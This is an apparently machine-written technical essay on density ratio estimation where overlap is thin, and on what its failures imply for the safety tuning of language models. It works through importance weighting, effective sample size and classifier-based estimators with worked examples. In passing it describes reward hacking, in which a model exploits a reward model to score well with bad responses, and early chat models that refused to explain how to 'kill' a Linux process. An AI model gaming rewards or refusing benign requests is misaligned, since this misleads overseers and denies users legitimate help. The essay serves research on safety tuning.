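# Density ratio estimation where data are rare, and what its failures mean for safety tuning

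## The question and the ideas it needs

A density ratio is how many times more likely an input is under one probability distribution than under another. Statisticians use it when they have data from one population and want to draw conclusions about a second. A polling firm does a simple version of this when its sample has too few young people and it counts each young respondent more than once. The method is known to work poorly when the first population has very few members like those of the second. The ratio for such members is large and hard to estimate, and a handful of data points can determine most of the result.

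Language models raise the same problem. A developer tunes a model on one collection of prompts (the questions and requests that people type into it) and then releases it to a public that sends different ones. A bad answer to some of those could do serious harm. A density ratio is supposed to connect the two collections, but it may fail to do so on the prompts where safety matters most. Whether it fails there depends a good deal on which ratio is meant.

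### Source, target and the weighting identity

The source distribution, p, is the distribution of the training inputs, and the target distribution, q, is the distribution of the inputs the model receives in use. The density ratio is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). A ratio of 5 means input x turns up five times as often in use as in training. If the two distributions are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere.

Most of the theory assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change between training and use while the correct output for a given input stays the same. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of hospitals whose patients differ in their demographic make-up, although the same symptoms point to the same disease in each. Under that assumption there is a standard remedy, importance weighting, which multiplies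 the loss on each source example (the penalty for a wrong output) by the example's density ratio. It rests on one identity:

E_q[loss] = E_p[w × loss]

The left side is the average loss over the target, which the developer wants to know, and the right side is a weighted average over the source, which the developer can measure. Kimura and Hino's *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits the method to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. The proof starts from the target average, which is the sum of q(x) × loss(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × loss(x), and the sum of these terms is the source average of w × loss. The division requires p(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) is. The method also relies on covariate shift, because a loss measured in the source applies to the target only if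 the right answer to x is the same in both.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorts the prompts in a safety training set by type of harm, and does the same for three pooled public benchmarks of harmful requests. The categories that each make up less than 5% of the training prompts total 14% of the training set and 39% of the benchmarks. If the benchmarks are the target, the density ratio is 39/14, or about 2.8, for these thinly covered categories and 61/86, or about 0.71, for the rest. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 20% of prompts in the thinly covered categories and to 5% of the others. The plain average over training prompts is 0.14 × 20% + 0.86 × 5%, or 7.1%. Weighting each prompt by its ratio gives 0.14 × 2.8 × 20% + 0.86 × 0.71 × 5%, or about 10.9%, which is the rate on the benchmarks.

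These ratios are averages over broad categories, though. Malware and cyberattacks make up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the benchmark prompts, a ratio of 5.6 across all malware prompts. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also reports that a classifier could tell individual benchmark prompts from training prompts almost perfectly, scoring 0.964 to 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is complete separation. The ratios for many individual prompts must therefore be far more extreme than 2.8 or 5.6. Some of the difference between the two sets may come from how benchmark writers phrase things, and benchmarks are themselves a stand-in for what real users send.

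The example worked because the shares were known. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) attaches the same condition to its own two-group illustration, in which the weights compensate for the shift "if we know the likelihood ratio". The ratio is usually unknown and has to be estimated, and Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, stress that the result of weighting depends heavily on how accurate the estimate is. They also note that weighting is useful when the model can't represent the true relationship. For example, the best straight-line fit to a curved relationship depends on where the data lie. If the family of curves being fitted includes the true one, enough data from either distribution will recover it.

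The ratio can also grow without limit, even when the source covers every point that the target does. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log(x) on the same interval, so the ratio goes to infinity as x approaches 0. This is a mild case of thin overlap, where the source covers a region of the target so sparsely that the ratio there is very large. An unsupported region is worse because the target puts some probability there and the source puts none, so no finite ratio exists.

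The covariate shift assumption is less likely to hold for text than for hospital records. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that leaving out a relevant variable can bias both the density ratio and the model of the outcome. For example, the correct response to a question about the lethal dose of a sedative may differ between a hospital's software and a homework site for teenagers, but x is identical in both cases if it records only the words of the question.

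### How developers tune a model for safety

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Safety tuning comes later and is meant to make the model decline harmful requests or handle them properly. According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), it typically uses curated safe data for supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

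In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with the responses it should give. One small experiment in *The Missing Half* (2026) used 100 harmful questions paired with refusals and 100 questions from XSTest, a test set for excessive refusal, paired with ordinary answers. The researchers included the ordinary answers because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls early chat models that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a program.

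RLHF starts with people comparing two responses to the same prompt and marking the better one, which gives a preference pair. The developer uses many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any response. The language model then responds to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores those responses, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this recipe, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. Leading developers now run many more rounds, but the parts are recognisably the same.

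A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a model that optimises hard against it can find bad responses that score well. To limit this, developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model, and penalise the new model for drifting away from it. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence here is the average, over the new model's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the new model gives the response to the probability that the reference model gives it. Some developers omit the penalty, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as recent examples.

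### The prompt ratio and the response ratio

That KL penalty contains a density ratio over responses, whereas w(x) in the weighting identity is a density ratio over inputs. The two are easy to confuse, and the argument about safety tuning depends on keeping them separate.

Take a prompt x and a response y, and ask how much likelier the pair is in deployment than in the data that trained the reward model. The probability of a pair is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given the prompt. Write π for the probability that a model gives a response, and suppose that the reference model wrote the responses in the training data. The ratio for the pair then splits into two factors:

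q(x)/p(x) × π_new(y given x)/π_ref(y given x)

The left factor is the prompt ratio and the right factor is the response ratio. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, split their measure of coverage the same way, arguing that the two shifts have "different operational causes and different mitigration strategies". Experimenters can also produce one shift without deliberately producing the other. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) created a prompt shift by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, and a response shift by having other models write the responses.

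Anyone who has both models can compute the response ratio. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given what came before, and the logarithms of those probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole response. If the new model gives a response a log-probability of −42.0 and the reference model gives it −44.3, the difference is 2.3 and the ratio is about 10. This ratio has no sampling error, though Lambert describes a small numerical error that arises because the software that generates responses and the software that updates the model can give slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. Even when the ratio is known, an extreme value can cause problems. Tang and colleagues note that the log ratio can be very large on rare samples and can destabilise training, which is why developers often clip it.

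The prompt ratio, by contrast, must be estimated from two piles of prompts, because nobody can write down the probability that a user will send a particular paragraph. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, regard estimating the ratio directly from text as infeasible. They first convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that places prompts of similar meaning near one another, and then train a classifier to predict which pile an embedding came from. If the piles are equally large and the classifier gives a prompt an 80% chance of coming from the target, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) reduces the embeddings to six numbers each to estimate a ratio between questions on college medicine and questions on clinical knowledge. Both methods estimate the ratio between summaries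 of prompts, and the estimate's accuracy depends on the summary, the classifier and the amount of data.

The response ratio also cannot replace the prompt ratio. When a training method compares two models on the same prompt, the probability of the prompt appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The response ratio can be 10 whether a thousand people send the prompt every hour or only one person ever sends it.

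### Rare, poorly covered and safety-critical

A prompt can easily have one of the following properties without the others: it is rare, the training data cover it poorly, or a wrong response to it could cause serious harm. People who worry about unusual prompts often conflate the three.

Questions about an obscure industrial toxin might make up one prompt in a million, both in training and in use, so their density ratio is exactly 1. A training set of 100,000 prompts will probably contain no such question, so the model may handle it badly. Reweighting would not help, because there is no example to weight, and the correct weight would be 1 if there were. Questions about a phone that went on sale last month may be common in use and almost absent from training, which makes the ratio huge, but hardly any of them are dangerous. A question about taking two ordinary painkillers together is safety-critical,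 common and possibly well covered in training.

Curated data can even push the ratio for harmful prompts below 1. Half of the questions in the small training set from *The Missing Half* are harmful. If one deployment prompt in a thousand were harmful, the ratio for harmful prompts as a group would be 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and importance weighting would reduce each refusal example to 1/500 of its usual weight. The training data might still contain no examples of a particular kind of attack.

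### The argument

With these terms in place, the worry takes the form of three premises:

1. Density ratios are unreliable where overlap is thin.
2. The safety tuning of language models depends on density ratios.
3. Safety-critical prompts lie where overlap is thin.

The conclusion is that safety tuning is unreliable on safety-critical prompts.

Statistics can settle most of premise 1. In a simulation, the researcher chooses p and q, and so can check the estimate against the true ratio. Theorems also describe how fast the error falls as data accumulate. This evidence is about estimated ratios, so it does not necessarily apply to ratios that can be computed, where the concern is instability.

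The evidence for premise 2 is in the training objectives, whose terms show which density ratio appears, if any. A method can depend on a ratio in two senses. It may calculate the ratio and multiply by it, or the ratio may govern how well the results carry over to deployment even though nobody calculates it. Tang and colleagues prove a bound of the second kind, in which the reward model's average error in deployment is at most its root-mean-square error on the training data times a coverage factor built from the density ratio. With a training error of 0.05 and a factor of 10, the bound is 0.5 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, though the actual error may be far lower. In this second, looser sense, almost any trained model depends on density ratios, and a better estimator would not remove the dependence.

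Testing premise 3 requires prompts from both the tuning data and the real traffic, with the dangerous ones marked in each. The toxin example shows why it is not enough to count how rarely dangerous prompts occur in the traffic.

"Density ratio" must also have the same meaning in each premise. If premise 1 is true of estimated prompt ratios and premise 2 is true only of computed response ratios, both can be true without the conclusion following. The conclusion could also be true for unrelated reasons. *Beyond Safe Data* collects findings that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples can undo it. Neither finding concerns how well the training prompts cover the deployment prompts. A harmful answer to an unusual prompt is therefore consistent with both the argument and these other explanations. Better evidence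 for the argument would be a failure rate that rises with the prompt ratio among prompts that are equally difficult and equally rare in use.

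## Overlap between two distributions and how it is measured

Premise 1 is that density ratios are unreliable where two distributions overlap little, so testing it requires a measure of overlap. Statisticians have several, and on one simple pair of distributions two of the standard measures differ by a factor of 90. Most of them also describe the distributions as a whole, which is a problem when the concern is one rare kind of request.

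### Four grades of overlap

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, survey density ratios in fields from chemistry to language models and grade overlap by how extreme the ratio gets. The best case is a bounded ratio, where no input is more than some fixed number of times likelier under the target than under the source. If the ratio is unbounded, the overlap is thin, and the next check is whether the second moment, E_p[w²], is finite. This is the average of the squared ratio over the source, and the variance of a weighted average depends on it. Ordinary error bars work, given enough data, only if the second moment is finite, although the weighted average still converges eventually if it is infinite. The worst case is an unsupported region, where more source data never helps.

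Bell curves give an example of each grade. Here N(a, b) is the normal distribution with mean a and variance b.

| Grade | Source | Target | Largest ratio | Second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded ratio | N(0, 1) | N(0, 0.5) | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| Thin, finite second moment | N(0, 1) | N(1, 1) | no limit | 2.72 |
| Thin, infinite second moment | N(0, 1) | N(0, 2) | no limit | infinite |
| Unsupported region | N(0, 1) without values above 2 | N(0, 1) | undefined above 2 | undefined |

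The third row comes from Sanz-Alonso (2016). *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* notes that the second moment is infinite for any such target with a variance of 2 or more. The KL divergence for that row is only 0.15 nats, so two distributions can look close by that measure even when the second moment is infinite.

Chen and colleagues warn against mistaking a region where the source distribution has no support for one where estimates are only noisy. Cutting off the largest weights makes the estimate more stable, but it can't recover an average over inputs that the source never produces. The opposite mistake is to treat thin overlap as no overlap, which leads an analyst to accept wider bounds than the data require.

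For prompts, the grades of overlap are partly a matter of degree. Only finitely many strings exist below a given length, so if the source covers the target, the density ratio has a maximum and its second moment is finite. These bounds are of little practical use if the maximum is as large as 10^40.

### Effective sample size

The commonest measure of overlap converts the weights into a number of examples. The effective sample size is the number of unweighted target examples that a weighted sample is worth:

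effective sample size = n / E_p[w²]

If the ratio is 1 everywhere, the effective sample size is n. In the earlier example with a uniform source and a target density of −log(x), the second moment of the ratio is 2. The effective sample size is therefore n/2, even though the ratio is unbounded.

An analyst who has only the weights can measure overlap by dividing the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. According to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), the result ranges from 1, when a single example holds all the weight, to n, when all n weights are equal. For example, if nine examples have weight 0.5 and a tenth has weight 5.5, the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 32.5. The result is 100/32.5, so the ten examples are equivalent to about 3 equally weighted ones.

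Now let the source be N(0, 1) and the target N(m, 1), so that the target is the same bell curve moved m units to the right. The density ratio is

w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2)

The log ratio is mx − m²/2, and x averages m under the target, so the average log ratio under the target, which is the KL divergence, is m²/2. The squared ratio is exp(2mx − m²). Under the source, exp(2mx) averages exp(2m²), so the second moment of the ratio is exp(m²) and the effective fraction of the sample is exp(−m²). At m = 3 that fraction is about 0.00012, so 10,000 examples give an effective sample size of about 1.2.

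The individual weights show why. A source example at 0 has a weight of 0.011, one at 3 has a weight of 90 and one at 4 has a weight of 1,800. Half of the target lies above 3, but only 13 or 14 of the 10,000 source examples do. An analyst who computed the effective sample size from a sample of 10,000 would usually get a few dozen rather than 1.2, because the sample would miss the very rare examples with the largest weights.

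The formula is also only a rule of thumb. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) traces it to a 1992 approximation by Kong that leaves out the quantity being averaged, so a developer gets the same effective sample size when estimating the average length of a response as when estimating the rate of harmful responses. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the derivation needs so many assumptions that the formula is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation.

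### How many examples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that about exp(KL) source examples are necessary and sufficient for the weighted average to be close to the truth with high probability. To see why, suppose that every input the target can produce has a density ratio of 90. The source then produces such inputs once in 90 draws on average, so a sample much smaller than 90 will probably contain none of them.

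The theorem gives the threshold only to within a factor of exp(s), where s is the typical fluctuation of the log ratio around its average. In the Gaussian example s equals m, so at m = 3 the threshold could be anywhere from about 4 examples (exp(1.5)) to about 1,800 (exp(7.5)). The explicit error bounds are looser still, and Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make them tight. For a loss between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an average error of no more than about 0.35 takes roughly 15 million examples.

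In November 2026, Beh, Flayac and colleagues closed the gap between the necessary and the sufficient number of examples in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. For a series of ever harder problems, they prove that the weighted estimate converges to the truth exactly when the density ratio of an input drawn from the target, divided by n, becomes negligible. This condition depends on the whole distribution of the log ratio, whereas the KL divergence is only its average. For the Gaussian example with growing m, exp(m²/2) examples are therefore not enough, and n must exceed this figure by a factor that grows faster than exp(cm) for every constant c. This is a result about limits, so it doesn't give the error for a particular m and n.

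| m | KL divergence (nats) | exp(KL) | Second moment | Effective examples out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 55 | 183 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 8,100 | 1.2 |

At m = 3 the second moment is 90 times larger than exp(KL). For inputs drawn from the target, exp(KL) is here the median density ratio and the second moment is the mean, which a few inputs with very large ratios pull up. Most of the mean comes from inputs around 6. The target goes above 6 only about once in 740 draws and the source about once in a billion, so the second moment is hard to estimate from samples. Sanz-Alonso used 100 million draws to estimate the sample size that the second moment requires at m = 3 and reports roughly 1,000, but putting the exact second moment into the same formula gives about 6,700.

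Sanz-Alonso attributes the disagreement to the figures' different purposes. The second moment controls the mean squared error, which can be infinite even when the method gives small errors almost every time. A moderate mean squared error is therefore sufficient but not necessary for weighting to work.

At m = 3, about one in 10,000 source examples falls above 3.72, where 24% of the target lies. A typical sample of 10,000 therefore represents the lower three quarters of the target tolerably, but has one example or none in the top quarter. Comparing the sample size with 90 overstates this coverage, and treating the sample as equivalent to 1.2 examples understates it.

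### A rare class that the overall measure misses

In the Gaussian example the poorly covered region is a large part of the target. Safety worries are usually about a small part. Suppose that class A is some kind of dangerous request which makes up 0.00001 of training prompts and 0.001 of deployment prompts, and that the developer has 100,000 training prompts. The density ratio for class A is 0.001/0.00001, or 100, and for everything else it is about 0.999. The second moment is

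0.00001 × 100² + 0.99999 × 0.999² ≈ 0.1 + 0.998 = 1.098

The effective fraction is 1/1.098, or 91%, so the 100,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 91,000. The KL divergence is 0.004 nats. The overlap is excellent by either measure, but the developer should expect only one training example of class A, with about a 37% chance of having none.

The effective sample size computed from the actual weights is an even worse measure, because it falls as coverage of class A improves. If the training set contains no class A prompts, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 100%. With one such prompt it is 91%, and with two it is 84%.

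The overall measure can still be accurate for the average failure rate, because class A is 0.1% of deployment and leaving it out shifts that average by at most about 0.1 percentage points. But a service that receives ten million prompts a day would get 10,000 class A requests daily, and giving the single class A example a weight of 100 doesn't add the information that a hundred examples would. The estimated failure rate for the class is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether the model fails on that example. One example is also too few to estimate the density ratio.

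Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for rare classes that gives a much more sensible answer. The required number is again about exp(KL), but the KL divergence now compares only the target's class A prompts with the whole source. This divergence is at least log(1/0.00001), so the developer needs at least 100,000 prompts, and comfortably more to be safe. With a million prompts, the expected number of class A examples is ten, and the chance of having none is below 0.005%. The requirement is higher if class A requests in deployment also differ from those in training. A divergence of 2 nats within the class multiplies the minimum by 7.4, to about 740,000. Beh and colleagues add that even a growing number of class A examples doesn't guarantee convergence, because the examples may all come from the wrong part of the class.

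Other overall checks have the same weakness. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's tests, the source tosses a fair coin 100 times and the target tosses a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The standard deviation estimated from the sample stayed fairly small throughout, which wrongly suggested that the estimate had converged. They propose checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, with 0.01 as a possible threshold. Class A passes this check too, since a single weight of 100 is only 0.1% of the total. They also give a counterexample to their check, in which the source picks a whole number from 1 to N with equal chances and the target picks N just over half the time. Until N turns up in the sample, all the weights are equal and show no sign of a problem.

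### Long sequences

Two distributions over text can also have little overlap simply because the text is long. The density ratio of a sequence is the product of the ratios of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the token ratios are independent and identically distributed, Chen and colleagues show that the second moment for T tokens is the second moment for one token raised to the power T. A second moment of 1.02 for one token would reduce the effective size of a sample of single tokens by only 2%. The second moment grows to 52 over 200 tokens and to about 400 million over 1,000 tokens.

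Measured response ratios show growth on this scale. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compares a model's first-turn and second-turn behaviour on AIME24, a competition mathematics problem set. The average log ratio was 0.13 per token and 142 per complete response. A log ratio of 142 means a ratio above 10^61, and the paper concludes that weighting whole responses is infeasible. *VESPO* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the product formula. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes how a few samples may dominate each model update when the weights are like these.

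Overlap can also be low at the level of single tokens. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the effective fraction over tokens as a model drifts away from the version that generated its training responses. The fraction fell below 50% when the average log ratio was −0.15 nats per token. For that average, the Gaussian formula gives exp(−0.30), or 74%, which is too high because most tokens keep a ratio near 1 and a few account for most of the change.

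Whether prompts behave the same way depends on how much new evidence each token adds about where the prompt came from. If training and deployment differ only in how often class A comes up, the ratio for a class A prompt is 100 whether it has ten words or a thousand, because once the topic is clear, more words add no evidence about the source. If the two groups of users also differ in language, formatting or how often they paste in long documents, the ratio can keep growing as the prompt gets longer.

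The share of sequences without support also grows with length. If 1% of the target's tokens, scattered at random, are ones the source never produces, then 99.3% of 500-token sequences contain at least one of them and have no finite ratio. The other 0.7% still have ordinary ratios, so Chen and colleagues go too far in stating that a single gap of this kind makes the two sequence distributions mutually singular, meaning that they don't overlap at all. For long sequences, though, their claim is nearly true.

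### Many features, and the choice of representation

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out what a bounded density ratio requires when each input has many features. They write about causal inference, where the two groups are treated and untreated people, but the same mathematics applies to target and source. Their condition, strict overlap, is that an input's probability of belonging to the first group, given its features, is always between η and 1 − η. If the groups are the same size and η = 0.01, the density ratio must stay between 1/99 and 99.

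That condition is stricter than it sounds when there are many features. D'Amour and colleagues prove that it caps the KL divergence at (1 − 2η) × log((1 − η)/η), which is 4.5 nats here, however many features there are. The divergence is a sum over features, in which each feature contributes the information it adds about the group beyond the earlier ones. Ten features can therefore contribute 0.45 nats each, while a thousand can average only 0.0045. Differences between the group means must also shrink, unless the features are so highly correlated that most of them are redundant. For uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, the average difference can be at most about 1 with a hundred features and 0.1 with ten thousand.

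If tokens are the features, long prompts are unlikely to meet this condition. Two groups of users whose writing differed by a steady 0.05 nats per token would reach the 4.5-nat cap after 90 tokens. The near-perfect classifier in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also suggests limited overlap. If the density ratio never exceeds B, no classifier can score above 1 − 1/(2B), so that classifier's top score of 0.998 requires a ratio of at least 250 for some prompts.

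Weighting can still work well when strict overlap fails. Two bell curves of equal width fail strict overlap whenever their centres differ, because the density ratio is unbounded. Yet when the centres are 0.1 standard deviations apart (m = 0.1), the effective fraction is still 99%. Certain worst-case guarantees require strict overlap, but an analyst who doesn't need them may be able to use a weaker condition.

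When overlap is poor, analysts often trim the data by dropping inputs that almost certainly belong to one group. If the groups are easy to tell apart, trimming removes most of the data. D'Amour and colleagues' bound implies that if the best classifier is right 99% of the time, at most 10% of inputs have a group probability between 0.1 and 0.9. After trimming, the analysis also covers only the inputs that remain, and a safety team may care most about those it dropped.

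Analysts don't need overlap in every token. Sanz-Alonso points out that distributions tend to move apart as the number of dimensions grows, but don't have to. D'Amour and colleagues describe two cases in which overlap in a shorter summary of the input can be enough. If the groups differ only through the summary, overlap in the summary guarantees overlap in the full input. If the outcome depends only on the summary, the full inputs don't need to overlap as long as the summaries do. For example, a third of deployment prompts might end with "Sent from my phone" while no training prompt does. Ignoring the signature removes this large unsupported region, and does no harm if the signature has no effect on the loss. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this idea conceptually straightforward but notes that the theory and methods for it are missing.

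For a language model, the second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the loss depends on what the model does as well as on what it should do. The model should refuse a request for a dangerous recipe whether it is written in plain English or as a scene in a play. If it refuses the plain request but answers the scene, the loss depends on phrasing too, and a summary of the request's meaning is not enough. Adding the phrasing to the summary brings back many of the dimensions that the summary was supposed to remove.

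A summary can also hide a gap. Suppose class A consists of chemistry questions, and chemistry as a whole makes up 2% of prompts in both training and deployment. An analyst who records only the subject of each prompt will find a ratio of 1, although the ratio for class A is still 100. Merging class A with ordinary chemistry questions is harmless if a model that has learned to handle the ordinary ones also handles class A correctly. The developer has to test the model on class A to find out, because comparing the two sets of prompts can't show whether it does.

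## How density ratio estimators fail when overlap is thin

The examples so far mostly took the density ratio as given. When it is estimated from two samples, the estimate can be wrong by many orders of magnitude even when training appears to go well. This happens when the two distributions are far apart or when a small class of inputs has too few source examples. Since 2020, researchers have made real progress on the first problem, but their methods help much less with the second, which is more worrying for safety.

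### From a classifier to a ratio

The usual method is the one that Lin and colleagues applied to embedded prompts, a classifier that tells target examples from source examples. Bayes' rule explains why its output yields the ratio. Let c(x) be the probability that x came from the target when the two samples are equally large. Then

c(x) = q(x) / [q(x) + p(x)]

When the source and target samples are the same size, dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) gives the density ratio, q(x)/p(x). When the sizes differ, the result must be multiplied by a scaling factor. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) gives the derivation and includes this correction. With 10,000 source prompts and 1,000 target prompts, for example, the scaling factor is 10. If the classifier's output is 80%, the odds are 4, so the density ratio is 4 × 10, or 40.

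The standard training loss is the logistic loss, −E_q[log c(x)] − E_p[log(1 − c(x))]. Each input x contributes −q(x) log c(x) − p(x) log(1 − c(x)), which is smallest when c(x) = q(x)/[q(x) + p(x)]. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best classifier therefore gives the exact density ratio, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate q and p separately.

Two other well-known methods fit the ratio directly. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) credits the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) to Sugiyama and colleagues in 2007 and least-squares importance fitting to Kanamori and colleagues in 2009. These methods and the logistic classifier all minimise a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function φ and one of its tangent lines. For a true ratio w and an estimate r, the divergence is

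φ(w) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(w − r)

It is zero when r = w and positive otherwise. The aim is to minimise its average over the source, which looks impossible because w is unknown. However, φ(w) doesn't depend on the estimate, so the analyst can drop it, and the weighting identity turns E_p[w × φ′(r)] into E_q[φ′(r)]. What remains is

E_p[r × φ′(r) − φ(r)] − E_q[φ′(r)]

The analyst can compute both averages from the samples. The older estimators differ only in the choice of φ, according to *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025), which applies this family of losses to language models. *BSO* (2026) applies the same family to safety tuning.

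| Estimator | φ(t) | Loss | Penalty for estimating 50 when the ratio is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (t − 1)² | E_p[r²] − 2E_q[r] | 2,500 |
| KLIEP | t log t − t | E_p[r] − E_q[log r] | 19 |
| Logistic | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | E_p[log(1 + r)] + E_q[log(1 + 1/r)] | 0.30 |

KLIEP requires the estimated ratio to average 1 over the source. Logistic loss penalizes confusing a ratio of 50 with one of 100 only slightly, because the corresponding classifier outputs are 98.0% and 99.0%. Least squares penalizes the same mistake severely, but its loss then depends heavily on the few source examples with large ratios.

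### Why easy separation gives bad ratios

Density ratio estimators fail when overlap is thin because the two samples are easy to separate. Choi and colleagues use a target of N(m, 1) and a source of N(−m, 1). The true log ratio is 2mx, so the classifier has to learn a slope of 2m. With m = 4 and 10,000 examples from each distribution, there is about a 53% chance that every target example is above zero and every source example is below zero. If that happens, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, because it moves every output closer to its correct label of 0 or 1, and no finite slope is best. The slope then depends on when training stops. At x = 1, the true slope of 8 gives a ratio of about 3,000, while a slope of 20 gives about 485 million.

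Only examples on the wrong side of zero limit the slope. At m = 3, each sample contains 13 or 14 of them. At m = 5, the analyst would need about 3.5 million examples from each distribution to expect even one. Choi and colleagues show that the required number grows exponentially with m².

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this failure the density-chasm problem and demonstrate it with a model that has one number to learn. Their target and source are normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations of 0.000001 and 1. The log ratio is

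log w(x) = log(1,000,000) − ax²

to a very close approximation, and the correct value of a is about 500 billion. The researchers fixed the height of the peak at its true value, so the model only had to learn how quickly the ratio falls away on either side. They found the minimum by searching a grid, which rules out a problem with the optimiser. With 10,000 examples from each distribution, the estimate was still far from the true value.

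Nearly all the target examples lie within 0.000004 of zero, and the closest source example is typically about 0.0001 away, so the classifier only has to place its boundary somewhere in the gap. Any value of a from about 3 billion to 500 billion does this with an average loss below 0.00001 per example, so the loss curve is almost flat over the whole range. In a typical sample, the loss is slightly lower at the small values than at the true one. But the ratios these values produce differ enormously. At 0.000003, which is well inside the target, the true ratio is about 11,000, but setting a to 3 billion gives 970,000. At 0.00002, the true ratio is effectively zero, and the same setting gives 300,000.

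In this experiment, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. A source example is informative if it falls within about 0.000005 of zero, where the two densities are comparable or the target's is higher, which happens about once in 240,000 draws. Changing the loss didn't help. Rhodes and colleagues found the same flat curve with KLIEP's loss (without its constraint) and with a squared error on the classifier's output.

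They also report that classifiers generally become inaccurate once the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats. This is a rule of thumb, and the classifier in their own toy example is inaccurate at only 13.3 nats. The limit must depend on the sample size. For 13.3 nats, exp(KL) is about 600,000, far more than the 10,000 examples they used. The limit also depends on the model. In *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics*, Antipov, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested a simple neural classifier on pairs of normal distributions. Its estimate was off by 10 nats when the true divergence was 10, but by only 0.8 when it was 40.

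A classifier's estimate can also stop increasing as two distributions move further apart. In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) compared two narrow normal distributions with a true divergence of 200 nats, which a classifier estimated at 22. When they moved the distributions further apart, to 356 nats, the estimate fell to 20. A log ratio of 20 corresponds to an output probability of 99.9999998%. Raising it to 200 would lower the loss by only about two billionths, so training does little to raise it further.

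Away from the data, the estimate depends on how the model extrapolates. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, point out that simple neural networks extrapolate in straight lines where they have no examples. If the network produces the log ratio, the ratio then grows exponentially, so an error of 1 in the slope makes the ratio wrong by a factor of 148 after five units.

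Very flexible models can also fail in another way, even when the distributions overlap well. KLIEP's loss rewards a high ratio at the target examples and a low one at the source examples, so a model that can treat every example separately will produce a huge spike at each target example and almost nothing elsewhere. *Unified Perspective on Probability Divergence via Maximum Likelihood Density Ratio Estimation* (2022) notes that this happens even if the two densities share the same support. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) proposes a corrected loss to prevent this overfitting. But when Srivastava and colleagues tried it on a problem with a true divergence of 100 nats, it estimated 1.6 nats, while an ordinary classifier estimated 29.

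### A rare class fails differently

Class A, the dangerous kind of request from the earlier example, has a true ratio of 100. Suppose the developer has 100,000 prompts from each distribution and can recognise class A perfectly. The deployment sample will contain about 100 class A prompts, and the training sample will contain one on average. The estimated ratio is the deployment count divided by the training count.

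| Class A prompts in the training sample | Probability | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | none |
| 1 | 0.37 | about 100 |
| 2 | 0.18 | about 50 |
| 3 | 0.06 | about 33 |

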